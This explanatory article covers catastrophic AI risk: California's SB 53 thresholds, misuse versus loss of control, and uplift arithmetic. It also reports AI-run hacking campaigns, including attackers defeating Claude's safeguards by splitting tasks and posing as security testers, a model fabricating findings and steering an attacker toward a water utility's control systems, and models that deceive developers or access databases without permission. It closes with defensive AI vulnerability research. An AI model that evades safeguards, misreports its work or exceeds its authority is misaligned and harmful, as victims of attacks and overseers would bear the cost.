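# Catastrophic Risk from AI: Cyberattacks, Chemical, Biological and Nuclear Weapons, and Loss of Control

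## What counts as a catastrophe and how AI could contribute to one

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that an AI system will contribute materially to a single event that kills or injures many people or causes very large damage. Discussion has centred on three routes: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; and AI systems that escape human control. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, covers all three.

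The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model (roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day) will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The size is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

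- providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The act's definition has some odd results. On a plain reading, it excludes a billion-dollar break-in if a criminal steers the model through it step by step, because the criminal is supervising the model. Equally close help to a terrorist with a nerve agent is covered, because the weapons clause has no condition about oversight. Each incident counts separately, so a series of smaller harms never qualifies as a catastrophe. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than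 an AI model.

Fifty casualties is a low threshold by some researchers' standards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic scale. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). That is more than a hundred times California's threshold but far below Chin's example. The lower threshold is more practical for research because events of that size have happened and people can study them. Its use is also spreading from law to research. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2026 paper on AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his group took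 its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion from frontier AI laws.

The grouping into three routes is older than the act. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the dangers by cause, under four headings. "Malicious use" covered people who set out to do harm, with bioterrorism as the leading example, and "rogue AIs" covered systems that people can no longer control. "AI race" covered competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, and "organizational risks" covered Chernobyl-like accidents inside the companies that build AI. The last two are reasons why a dangerous model gets built or released. Later lists tend to name the routes by which such a model could then cause harm.

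The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, groups risks under three headings. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control and ordinary unreliability. Systemic risks are slower effects on jobs and human autonomy. California's legislature made nearly the same split when it wrote of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". Chin also records that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses much the same list without manipulation.

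### Who intends the harm

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to cause. Loss of control, which need not involve a person who intends harm, is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them, or can do so only by accepting very great losses.

When weapons are involved, a person nearly always intends the harm, so Chin classes CBRN risk as intentional, with humans as the actors. Cyberattacks can happen with or without human intent. If an extortionist tells an AI system to break into a hospital's servers, that is misuse. But if its developer set it a harmless task, and it broke in because the servers held something useful for the task, then no human intended the break-in, and what matters is whether anybody can stop the system. The damage might look the same to the hospital in both cases. But vetting customers and arresting extortionists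 would not prevent the second case, which calls for better training, tighter confinement and closer monitoring.

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An unintended break-in does not by itself meet that definition, nor does a system that misbehaves briefly before someone switches it off. To meet it, a system would need certain capabilities, tendencies and access, which they treat as separate conditions. California's threshold is again lower, since a model only has to evade its developer or user once if the harm is large enough.

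Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A person might release an uncontrollable AI system on purpose, which Hendrycks and colleagues counted as malicious use. Such an event seems best described as misuse that may end as loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, recommends that policymakers check whether each proposal treats humans, AI systems or some combination of them as the relevant actor. This is useful because people who argue about "AI risk" often have different actors in mind.

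### Models, safeguards and uplift

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Because that standard changes as models improve, California's SB 53 instead uses a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including any later rounds of training. This threshold is only a proxy for capability. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition, and the legislature noted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also come to pose catastrophic risks.

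An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no human input. Agents matter so much for both hacking and loss of control because they can carry out these steps themselves, whereas a chatbot that explains how a network works leaves the user to act on the explanation.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep probing. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that these layers together make consistent misuse very hard, though not impossible, for a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set by training), run it privately and alter it, so its developer can no longer withdraw it or enforce safeguards.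 Casper said that retraining such a model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful skills costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that a search of the sharing platform Hugging Face finds some 15,000 models that users have already "uncensored". He estimated that open models trail the most advanced closed models by about six months. If that is right, a dangerous capability in a well-guarded closed model is likely to appear in a poorly guarded open one within a year.

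Alignment is how far an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is a mismatch between them. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The behavior it had learned fitted every training example but wasn't what the researchers wanted. Safeguards address a different problem, which is users with harmful intentions. Alignment can get in the way of safeguards, because a model that faithfully serves whoever is using it would also serve a terrorist.

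Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed with AI than with the other tools they have, such as a search engine. If a search engine would have helped an attacker just as much, the uplift is zero, however alarming the model's answer looks. SB 53's exclusion for public information rests on a similar idea, but it is a cruder test. A model might add a good deal using only public facts, by picking out the relevant ones and explaining what went wrong when a step fails. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could give novices this kind of help in biology.

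### Attempts multiplied by success

A small calculation shows why uplift matters even when success remains very unlikely. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

*Expected successful attacks a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds*

Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. On average, one attack would succeed per century. If AI raised each group's chance to 1 in 1,000, almost every attempt would still fail, and someone who watched a few dozen would probably see only failures. But an attack would now succeed once a decade on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten years would rise from about 10% to about 63%.

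AI can increase expected harm by making more people able to attempt an attack, raising the chance that each attempt succeeds, and increasing the harm each success does. Expected harm is the product of these three quantities, so an AI that doubled all three would multiply it by eight.

The Federation of American Scientists applies to AI a version of a formula that national security analysts have long used: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers the attackers and their abilities, vulnerability covers the weak points that let an attack through, and consequence covers the damage that follows. The Federation is concerned that AI may increase all three at once. To show how severe the consequences can be, it cites NotPetya, malicious software that spread automatically between connected systems and did widespread damage far beyond its original target. NotPetya did not involve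 AI, but a more adaptable program might do even more damage.

If AI enables more people to attempt an attack, the risk grows in proportion only if the newcomers are as likely to try, and to succeed, as the experts were. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access, so if AI assistants multiply that number by orders of magnitude, the risk grows by orders of magnitude too. But suppose that the 100 groups in the earlier example, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, are joined by 900 groups of novices, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Attempts increase tenfold, while expected successes rise only from 0.1 to 0.109 a year. The added risk therefore depends on how much AI improves the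 novices' chances, which may be limited by a lack of materials and equipment rather than knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say that it remains difficult to assess how far such barriers still constrain people who want these weapons.

The same arithmetic works for loss of control if "attempts" means the tasks that agents carry out. The number of tasks is enormous, and nobody has to intend the harm. If the chance of an event were one in a billion per task, for example, a billion tasks a year would lead to one event a year on average. The calculation is less reliable here, however, because copies of a model share its flaws, so a fault that appears in one run may appear in thousands of others on the same day.

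The risk formula is also unreliable for deliberate attacks. The Federation of American Scientists warns that its formula is a heuristic, not a literal equation, because the factors influence one another. Attackers adapt, weak points shift as defenders respond, and the damage from one event changes what people do next. For example, a first successful attack might inspire imitators and also frighten governments into building defences, which would increase the number of attempts but lower their chance of success. The formula helps identify which quantity an argument depends on, but it doesn't provide a value for that quantity.

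### Few events to count

Catastrophes in which AI played a material part are too rare for anyone to estimate their risk from past cases, as insurers do with millions of car accidents, and in some domains there have been none. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that there have been no major biological or chemical incidents so far, and that this lack of cases and the smaller share of open research make the risk in those domains more uncertain.

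A few years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. If catastrophes happen once a century on average, the chance of four years without one is about 96%. If they happen once a decade, it is still about 67%. Four such years therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.4, which should hardly change the mind of anyone who already had a view. This calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the models at the end of the four years are far more capable than those at the beginning, so the early part of the record is little evidence of the present risk.

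Researchers can try to build the estimate from its parts, as *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does for biology. AI companies already test what their models know, but these tests do not show how much the overall risk of an attack would rise. According to a summary by GovAI, the research institute that published the paper, its method uses a simple risk model to link test results to that risk, with inputs drawn from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the historical cases predate capable AI, and the experts have never seen the event they are estimating.

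Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lead to useless or harmful measures but waiting for proof may allow the harm to happen first. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see California's SB 53 mainly as an attempt to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

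Near misses would be the most useful entries in such a record because they are more common than catastrophes. Singer and colleagues point out that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. Most of the act's incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The record may therefore omit a case where an agent breaks into a third party's computers but injures nobody and doesn't deceive its developer. OpenAI, one of the companies the act covers, asked California in 2026 to go further and require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, as Engadget reported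 in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

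## Hacking campaigns carried out largely by AI, 2025 to 2026

Cyberattacks offer more cases to study than any other route to catastrophe. Since late 2025, companies and governments have described a series of break-ins in which AI agents did most of the hands-on work. None was a catastrophe by California's standard, but they show in fair detail what AI now does for attackers.

Most break-ins go through roughly the same stages, with or without AI:

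- In reconnaissance, the attacker works out which computers and services the target has and which of them outsiders can reach.
- To get in, the attacker uses a stolen password or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not allow.
- From the first machine the attacker collects more passwords and moves to other machines. Security specialists call this lateral movement.
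- The attacker then copies out whatever is worth having. Someone who wanted to do damage would delete data or shut machines down at this point instead.
- Many attackers also leave themselves a way back in.

### Spying on about 30 organisations, 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the earliest of the three campaigns. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its Claude models to try to hack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

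Human attackers chose the targets. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attackers also falsely told the model that they worked for security firms testing defences. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, faster than any person could type them.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The percentage measures labour and is a poor guide to who was in charge, because a person decided in those few minutes whether to attack at all. The review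 would also matter under California's SB 53, since a court might well count ten minutes of it as meaningful human oversight.

At one technology company, Claude searched databases and picked out proprietary information. From other victims it took passwords, system settings and sensitive operational data. It also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it was describing the models of 2025.

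The persistence of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because the company released none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Anthropic also sells AI to defenders, and it used its own report on the operation to argue that they need it.

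### Nine Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026

The next case left much better evidence. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, came across the campaign while looking for traces that hackers had left in public view. The traces of this campaign included long conversations between the attacker and Claude.

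Check Point Research describes a single operator whose 1,088 prompts, typed over 34 sessions, led the AI to run 5,317 commands. That is about five commands per prompt, so this person seems to have steered the AI more closely than the spies of 2025 did. Gambit estimates that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. GPT analyzed data from 305 internal servers and produced 2,597 reports, which the attacker fed back to Claude. The attacker's role was to choose what to go after, though they often asked Claude where else to find government identities.

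Gambit lists the federal tax authority, the electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility among the victims. It says the attacker took 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and millions of property records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the first figure cannot be a count of living residents. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco, another alleged victim, denied that it had suffered one.

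The attacker needed about 40 minutes to get past Claude's safeguards, and Claude still refused some requests afterwards. At one point it told the attacker that a legitimate security tester has no need to hide what they are doing. OpenAI said that its models had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's finding that ChatGPT advised on how to move through the networks and how likely the operation was to be noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts.

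Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so a second analysis is useful. Dragos, an industrial security firm, reviewed more than 350 files from the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility. Its report *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude, while mapping the utility's office network, identified one server as a gateway towards the systems that run physical equipment. The attacker had shown no previous interest in such systems or knowledge of them. Claude then tried to log in and failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

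This near miss is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the stolen records are. An attacker looking for identity data ended up trying, and failing, to get into a city's water system because the model had pointed it out. Dragos concluded that current models gave attackers no new abilities against industrial equipment but made it easier to find.

### A group in Changsha and its fifty targets, 2026

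Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province, ran one of these operations. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one member of the group was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic calls their work espionage but does not name a sponsor.

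The group targeted roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance, manufacturing and government. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also got into a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them.

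Anthropic gives no percentage for AI's share of the work this time, but it was clearly large. A lead agent divided the scouting and the work inside networks among many other agents, and a shared memory let each session resume where the last had stopped. Thirteen agents gathered public material, including US military documents, on a fixed schedule. Others searched security products for unknown flaws while the agents' operators were away, and one effort produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

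The people built the tools, read the output and took over during some intrusions. They did hands-on work only against victims inside China, so agents may have taken the Southeast Asian records with little human direction, although Anthropic does not say so. Anthropic also does not explain how it discovered the group.

The attackers stole far less than those in Mexico did, but they stand out because they were students. In 2025 Anthropic had described a well-resourced, professional state operation, and a year later it found these students running a comparable system against more targets.

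### What AI has made cheaper

Reconnaissance has probably changed most, since agents can do the tedious work of cataloguing many organisations at once. AI has also made it faster to prepare the tools for a break-in. Dragos judged that it cut days or weeks of such work in Mexico to hours. Intruders can also move through a victim's systems very quickly. In one criminal case in Anthropic's September report, an intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

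Reading stolen data is the least discussed part of the work that AI saves hackers. A thief who copied the contents of 305 servers used to need a staff to find out what was in them, which limited how much anyone bothered to steal. A language model removes most of that work.

People still choose the targets and decide how to profit from the attacks. Most of the methods are old. Anthropic found that none of the operations it described in September depended on a technique wholly new to defenders. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly concluded in an alert of 30 November 2026 that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets but does not change the weaknesses they exploit (covered in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*).

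That leaves defenders who have not taken basic security measures at greater risk than those who have. It also means that AI has so far increased the number of attempts more clearly than the harm each one does. In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September report, a person directed every step.

### Artex and the attacks of autumn 2026

A larger wave of attacks came after a Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026. Artex is a free tool that connects to almost any language model and directs it through the stages of an intrusion. The engineer said he had no part in the attacks and took the tool down in October, but copies were already circulating. The FBI issued an alert on 13 November. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the bureau found some intruders went from choosing a target to holding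 privileged access in under three hours.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gathers the known cases. A Chinese espionage group used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine. That is a success rate of under 5%, but the group had nearly seven times as many targets as the spies of 2025. A gang in South Korea attacked more than 90 organisations and stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with Artex.

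In October, attackers broke into ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, and targeted its customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the breach gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments, whereas iAfrica reports attempts to access that many, of which the security firm Huntress has identified at least 162 as compromised.

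Most of the attackers the FBI examined ran Artex on Chinese models, mainly cheap ones from DeepSeek that had no visible safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. In the earlier campaigns, the defence that worked was for the AI company to notice and ban the attackers' accounts. The use of these models weakens that defence, because someone who runs an open-weight model privately has no account to ban.

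On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau did not name the victims. LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, lists recent incidents at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Department of Agriculture. Officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China who used Artex, but no agency has confirmed this, and nobody yet knows the full extent of the intrusions.

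### From stolen data to stopped services

The three campaigns were aimed at stealing data, as were most of the Artex attacks, as far as anyone has established. Stolen data can ruin people through fraud or blackmail, but the harm is usually slow and spread across many separate incidents, so it rarely amounts to one event with mass casualties. A theft of money can exceed California's financial threshold on its own. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), a Financial Times article, mentions the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance this year, which is more than six times that threshold.

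Disruption causes harm immediately, and the harm grows with every hour it continues. Water pumps and phone networks soon stop when the power fails. Hospitals that cannot open their records have to delay treatment, and when payment systems fail, people cannot buy food or fuel.

Hackers who can steal data from ordinary office computers can often cause disruption too, because the access needed to copy a database often also lets them delete it. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said in a company blog post quoted by Live Science that the Mexican attack could just as easily have wiped all the data and left the systems beyond recovery.

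Industrial equipment is harder to attack because the attacker has to reach the control system and understand what it controls. Wilson recalls that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, took years and required a physical replica of the Iranian machinery. Experts told him that the advantage has shifted most towards attackers in this area so far. In 2026 hackers reached the control systems of American water utilities and turned up the temperature in hundreds of supermarket freezers across Europe. The freezer attacks spoiled some food, but the same kind of access at a water plant could hurt people.

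The NotPetya attack of June 2017, which did not involve AI, gives an idea of how much damage a cyberattack can do. Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya program in an update to accounting software widely used in Ukraine. It spread by itself through company networks and made the computers it reached unusable. Within hours it had crippled the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

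The second failure was an accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. As Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure* notes, fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines crashed, yet the failure disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion among the 500 largest American companies.

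Both events caused well over $1 billion in damage, though neither has a recorded death toll anywhere near 50. In the CrowdStrike case, only 1% of computers stopped, but the damage was disproportionate because the customers for that sort of software are typically large organisations that others depend on.

### Could a cyberattack be catastrophic?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Many security specialists think such scenarios distract from the crime and spying already under way. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, said the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine" but worse than most people realise.

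Some data support sceptics' view that AI has not greatly increased cybercrime. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, counted about 1,500 cyber-extortion incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, growth of roughly 36% a year. It counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a pace that would put the full year about 41% above 2025, so AI has hardly changed the growth rate. Orange also found that none of the 7,500 was an automated hack run by AI. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, says most criminals use AI to trick people into giving up passwords because that is cheaper than hunting for unknown software flaws.

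They can also point out that systems vary, so an attack built for one power station may do nothing to another, as the effort behind Stuxnet suggests. Engineers also repair outages. A Microsoft failure on 12 November 2026 cut off email in 70 countries and kept British hospital staff from systems they use to share patient information, but it lasted only about a day. It was one of a string of failures that month, which also grounded flights across the United States. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence that an attack caused them. Nobody has tied mass casualties to any attack run by AI.

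Orange's count of zero may be too low. It depends on what "run by AI" means, and people who track extortion from the outside may not be able to tell how an attacker worked. Anthropic, which could see the prompts, describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole login credentials for more than 40 corporate cloud environments in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Orange's count also stops at September, before the worst of the Artex attacks.

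The argument from variety is strong for power stations but weak for the software around them. Airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies may all rely on the same operating systems, cloud providers and security products, as Business Standard points out. An attacker who gets into one supplier can reach its customers without breaking into each one separately, which is how NotPetya spread and what the ConnectWise attackers were trying to do. Variety may also protect less than it used to, because much of the protection came from the time intruders needed to understand an unfamiliar system, and in Monterrey Claude identified the industrial gateway within hours.

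Recovering from a cyberattack depends on having intact backups. Maersk reinstalled some 45,000 computers in about ten days after NotPetya, but it was lucky that a power cut in Ghana had kept the last good copy of a crucial directory offline. Anthropic's September report describes a lone activist who corrupted a victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the intruder back in. If an attack hit hundreds of organisations at once, they would also be competing for the same few repair crews.

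On this evidence, a billion-dollar cyberattack is realistic. NotPetya was one, and an AI-run version would need an attacker who wanted to do damage and a well-chosen supplier to compromise, but not a new kind of weapon. A single attack that kills fifty people is much less certain. It would probably have to cause physical damage, or cut off power, water or hospital care for longer than backups could cover, and no AI-run attack has come close to that.

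Attackers' motives may have limited the damage as much as the difficulty of causing it. Extortionists want victims who can still pay, and spies want to stay unnoticed, so those with the best access have had good reasons not to break anything. A war could quickly give states a reason to do so. Anthropic saw signs that the spies of 2025 had passed lasting access to other teams, and Hutchins suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling their most advanced ways to break into systems. "We don't really see what they have, only what they use," he told Wilson.

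## AI that finds and repairs software flaws

An AI agent that can read and test code well enough to break into a network can also help the code's owner find the flaws first. The largest public test of this defensive use is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to find and repair flaws without human help in open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

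### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the winning system, reconstructed the final in *SoK* from the organisers' database and the teams' code. The seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges, which the organisers had built from 24 real programs such as the file-transfer tool curl. In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. In the other 32, the system was given a recent change to the code and had to work out whether the change had introduced a flaw. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

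The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities. They wrote most of them by hand, imitating old flaws, because a language model might have seen a genuine old flaw and its repair in its training data. Systems could earn points in four ways:

- 1 to 2 points for a proof, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave;
- 3 to 6 points for a patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working;
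- 0.5 to 1 point for judging correctly whether a warning from a conventional scanning tool was real;
- up to 7 points for correctly linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to one flaw, with a penalty of up to 7 for a wrong link.

Proofs, patches and judgements lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. The organisers also multiplied each score by a factor for accuracy, which Team Atlanta, the winner, gives as 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. The penalty for guessing was therefore fairly small, though it kept the team Theori out of second place.

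In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Andrew Carney reported at the award ceremony that the systems had found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organisers later found that they had planted 63 flaws, not 70, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected figures as 86% found and 68% patched. These percentages are for all seven systems together, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. The 54 million lines of code they searched are also a combined total.

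No single system did as well. The results below are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published, and they may include a few real flaws as well as planted ones.

| Team | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Share of its patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 79% |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 32% |
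| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| All seven together (planted flaws only) | 54 | 43 | – |

The security company Trail of Bits (2025) gives the same figures, 28 and 19, for its own system. The best system found at most two-thirds of the planted flaws and repaired about half. The gaps between teams reflect reliability as much as skill. 42-b3yond-6ug proved nearly as many flaws as the winner, but it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory after sending more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

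To see how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues tested them with plain fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks. Without a language model, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competitors' systems found 22 that fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in challenges that showed the systems a recent code change. The language models seem to have helped most where they could read a change, reason about what it had broken and write an input to trigger the flaw.

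Repairs were harder to judge than discoveries. Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to the 2025 version of Claude Code, and 53 of its patches passed every automatic test, but experts who read those patches rejected 20. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by capping how many times an endless loop could run. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. Today's models probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone who knows the program still has to read each patch.

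DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, which looks too low for fixing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total. At $152 each, that would cover about 2,360 successful tasks, several times the number of distinct results, so the average probably counts repeats. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, which is still less than some companies pay outsiders just to report a serious one.

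The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. These are better evidence of practical value than the planted flaws, which were designed to be found. But the organisers judged every patch themselves, and the score did not depend on whether a program's maintainers accepted the patch or any user installed it.

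### Project Glasswing and early access for defenders

By 2026 the strongest models could find flaws far faster than the systems of 2025. Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders a head start with one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public. The company judged that such models could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first of about 50 partners. OpenAI had launched a similar tool, Aardvark, in late 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*, and Amazon and Microsoft were running their own agents.

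Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairs there lagged far behind discovery. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious candidates and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It said patches took two weeks on average, but that figure leaves out the slow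 cases, because it can include only flaws that had already been patched and the project was less than seven weeks old.

By 2 November the number of candidates had grown to 37,966, according to Anthropic's dashboard. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Maintainers had received 1,862 reports through this process and another 3,225 directly from Anthropic, some of which may be false alarms. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, only 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, VulnCheck, 2026).

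Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a rate of 0.6%. This is too harsh, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that nobody has yet checked. Comparing the fixes with the roughly 5,100 reports that maintainers received is fairer and gives about 4%. The true rate may be higher, since Garrity has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Many reports also reached maintainers only in the autumn, but about 2,100 had gone out by early September, when Garrity last checked the ledger (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026), so 15 fixes in the next two months is very few.

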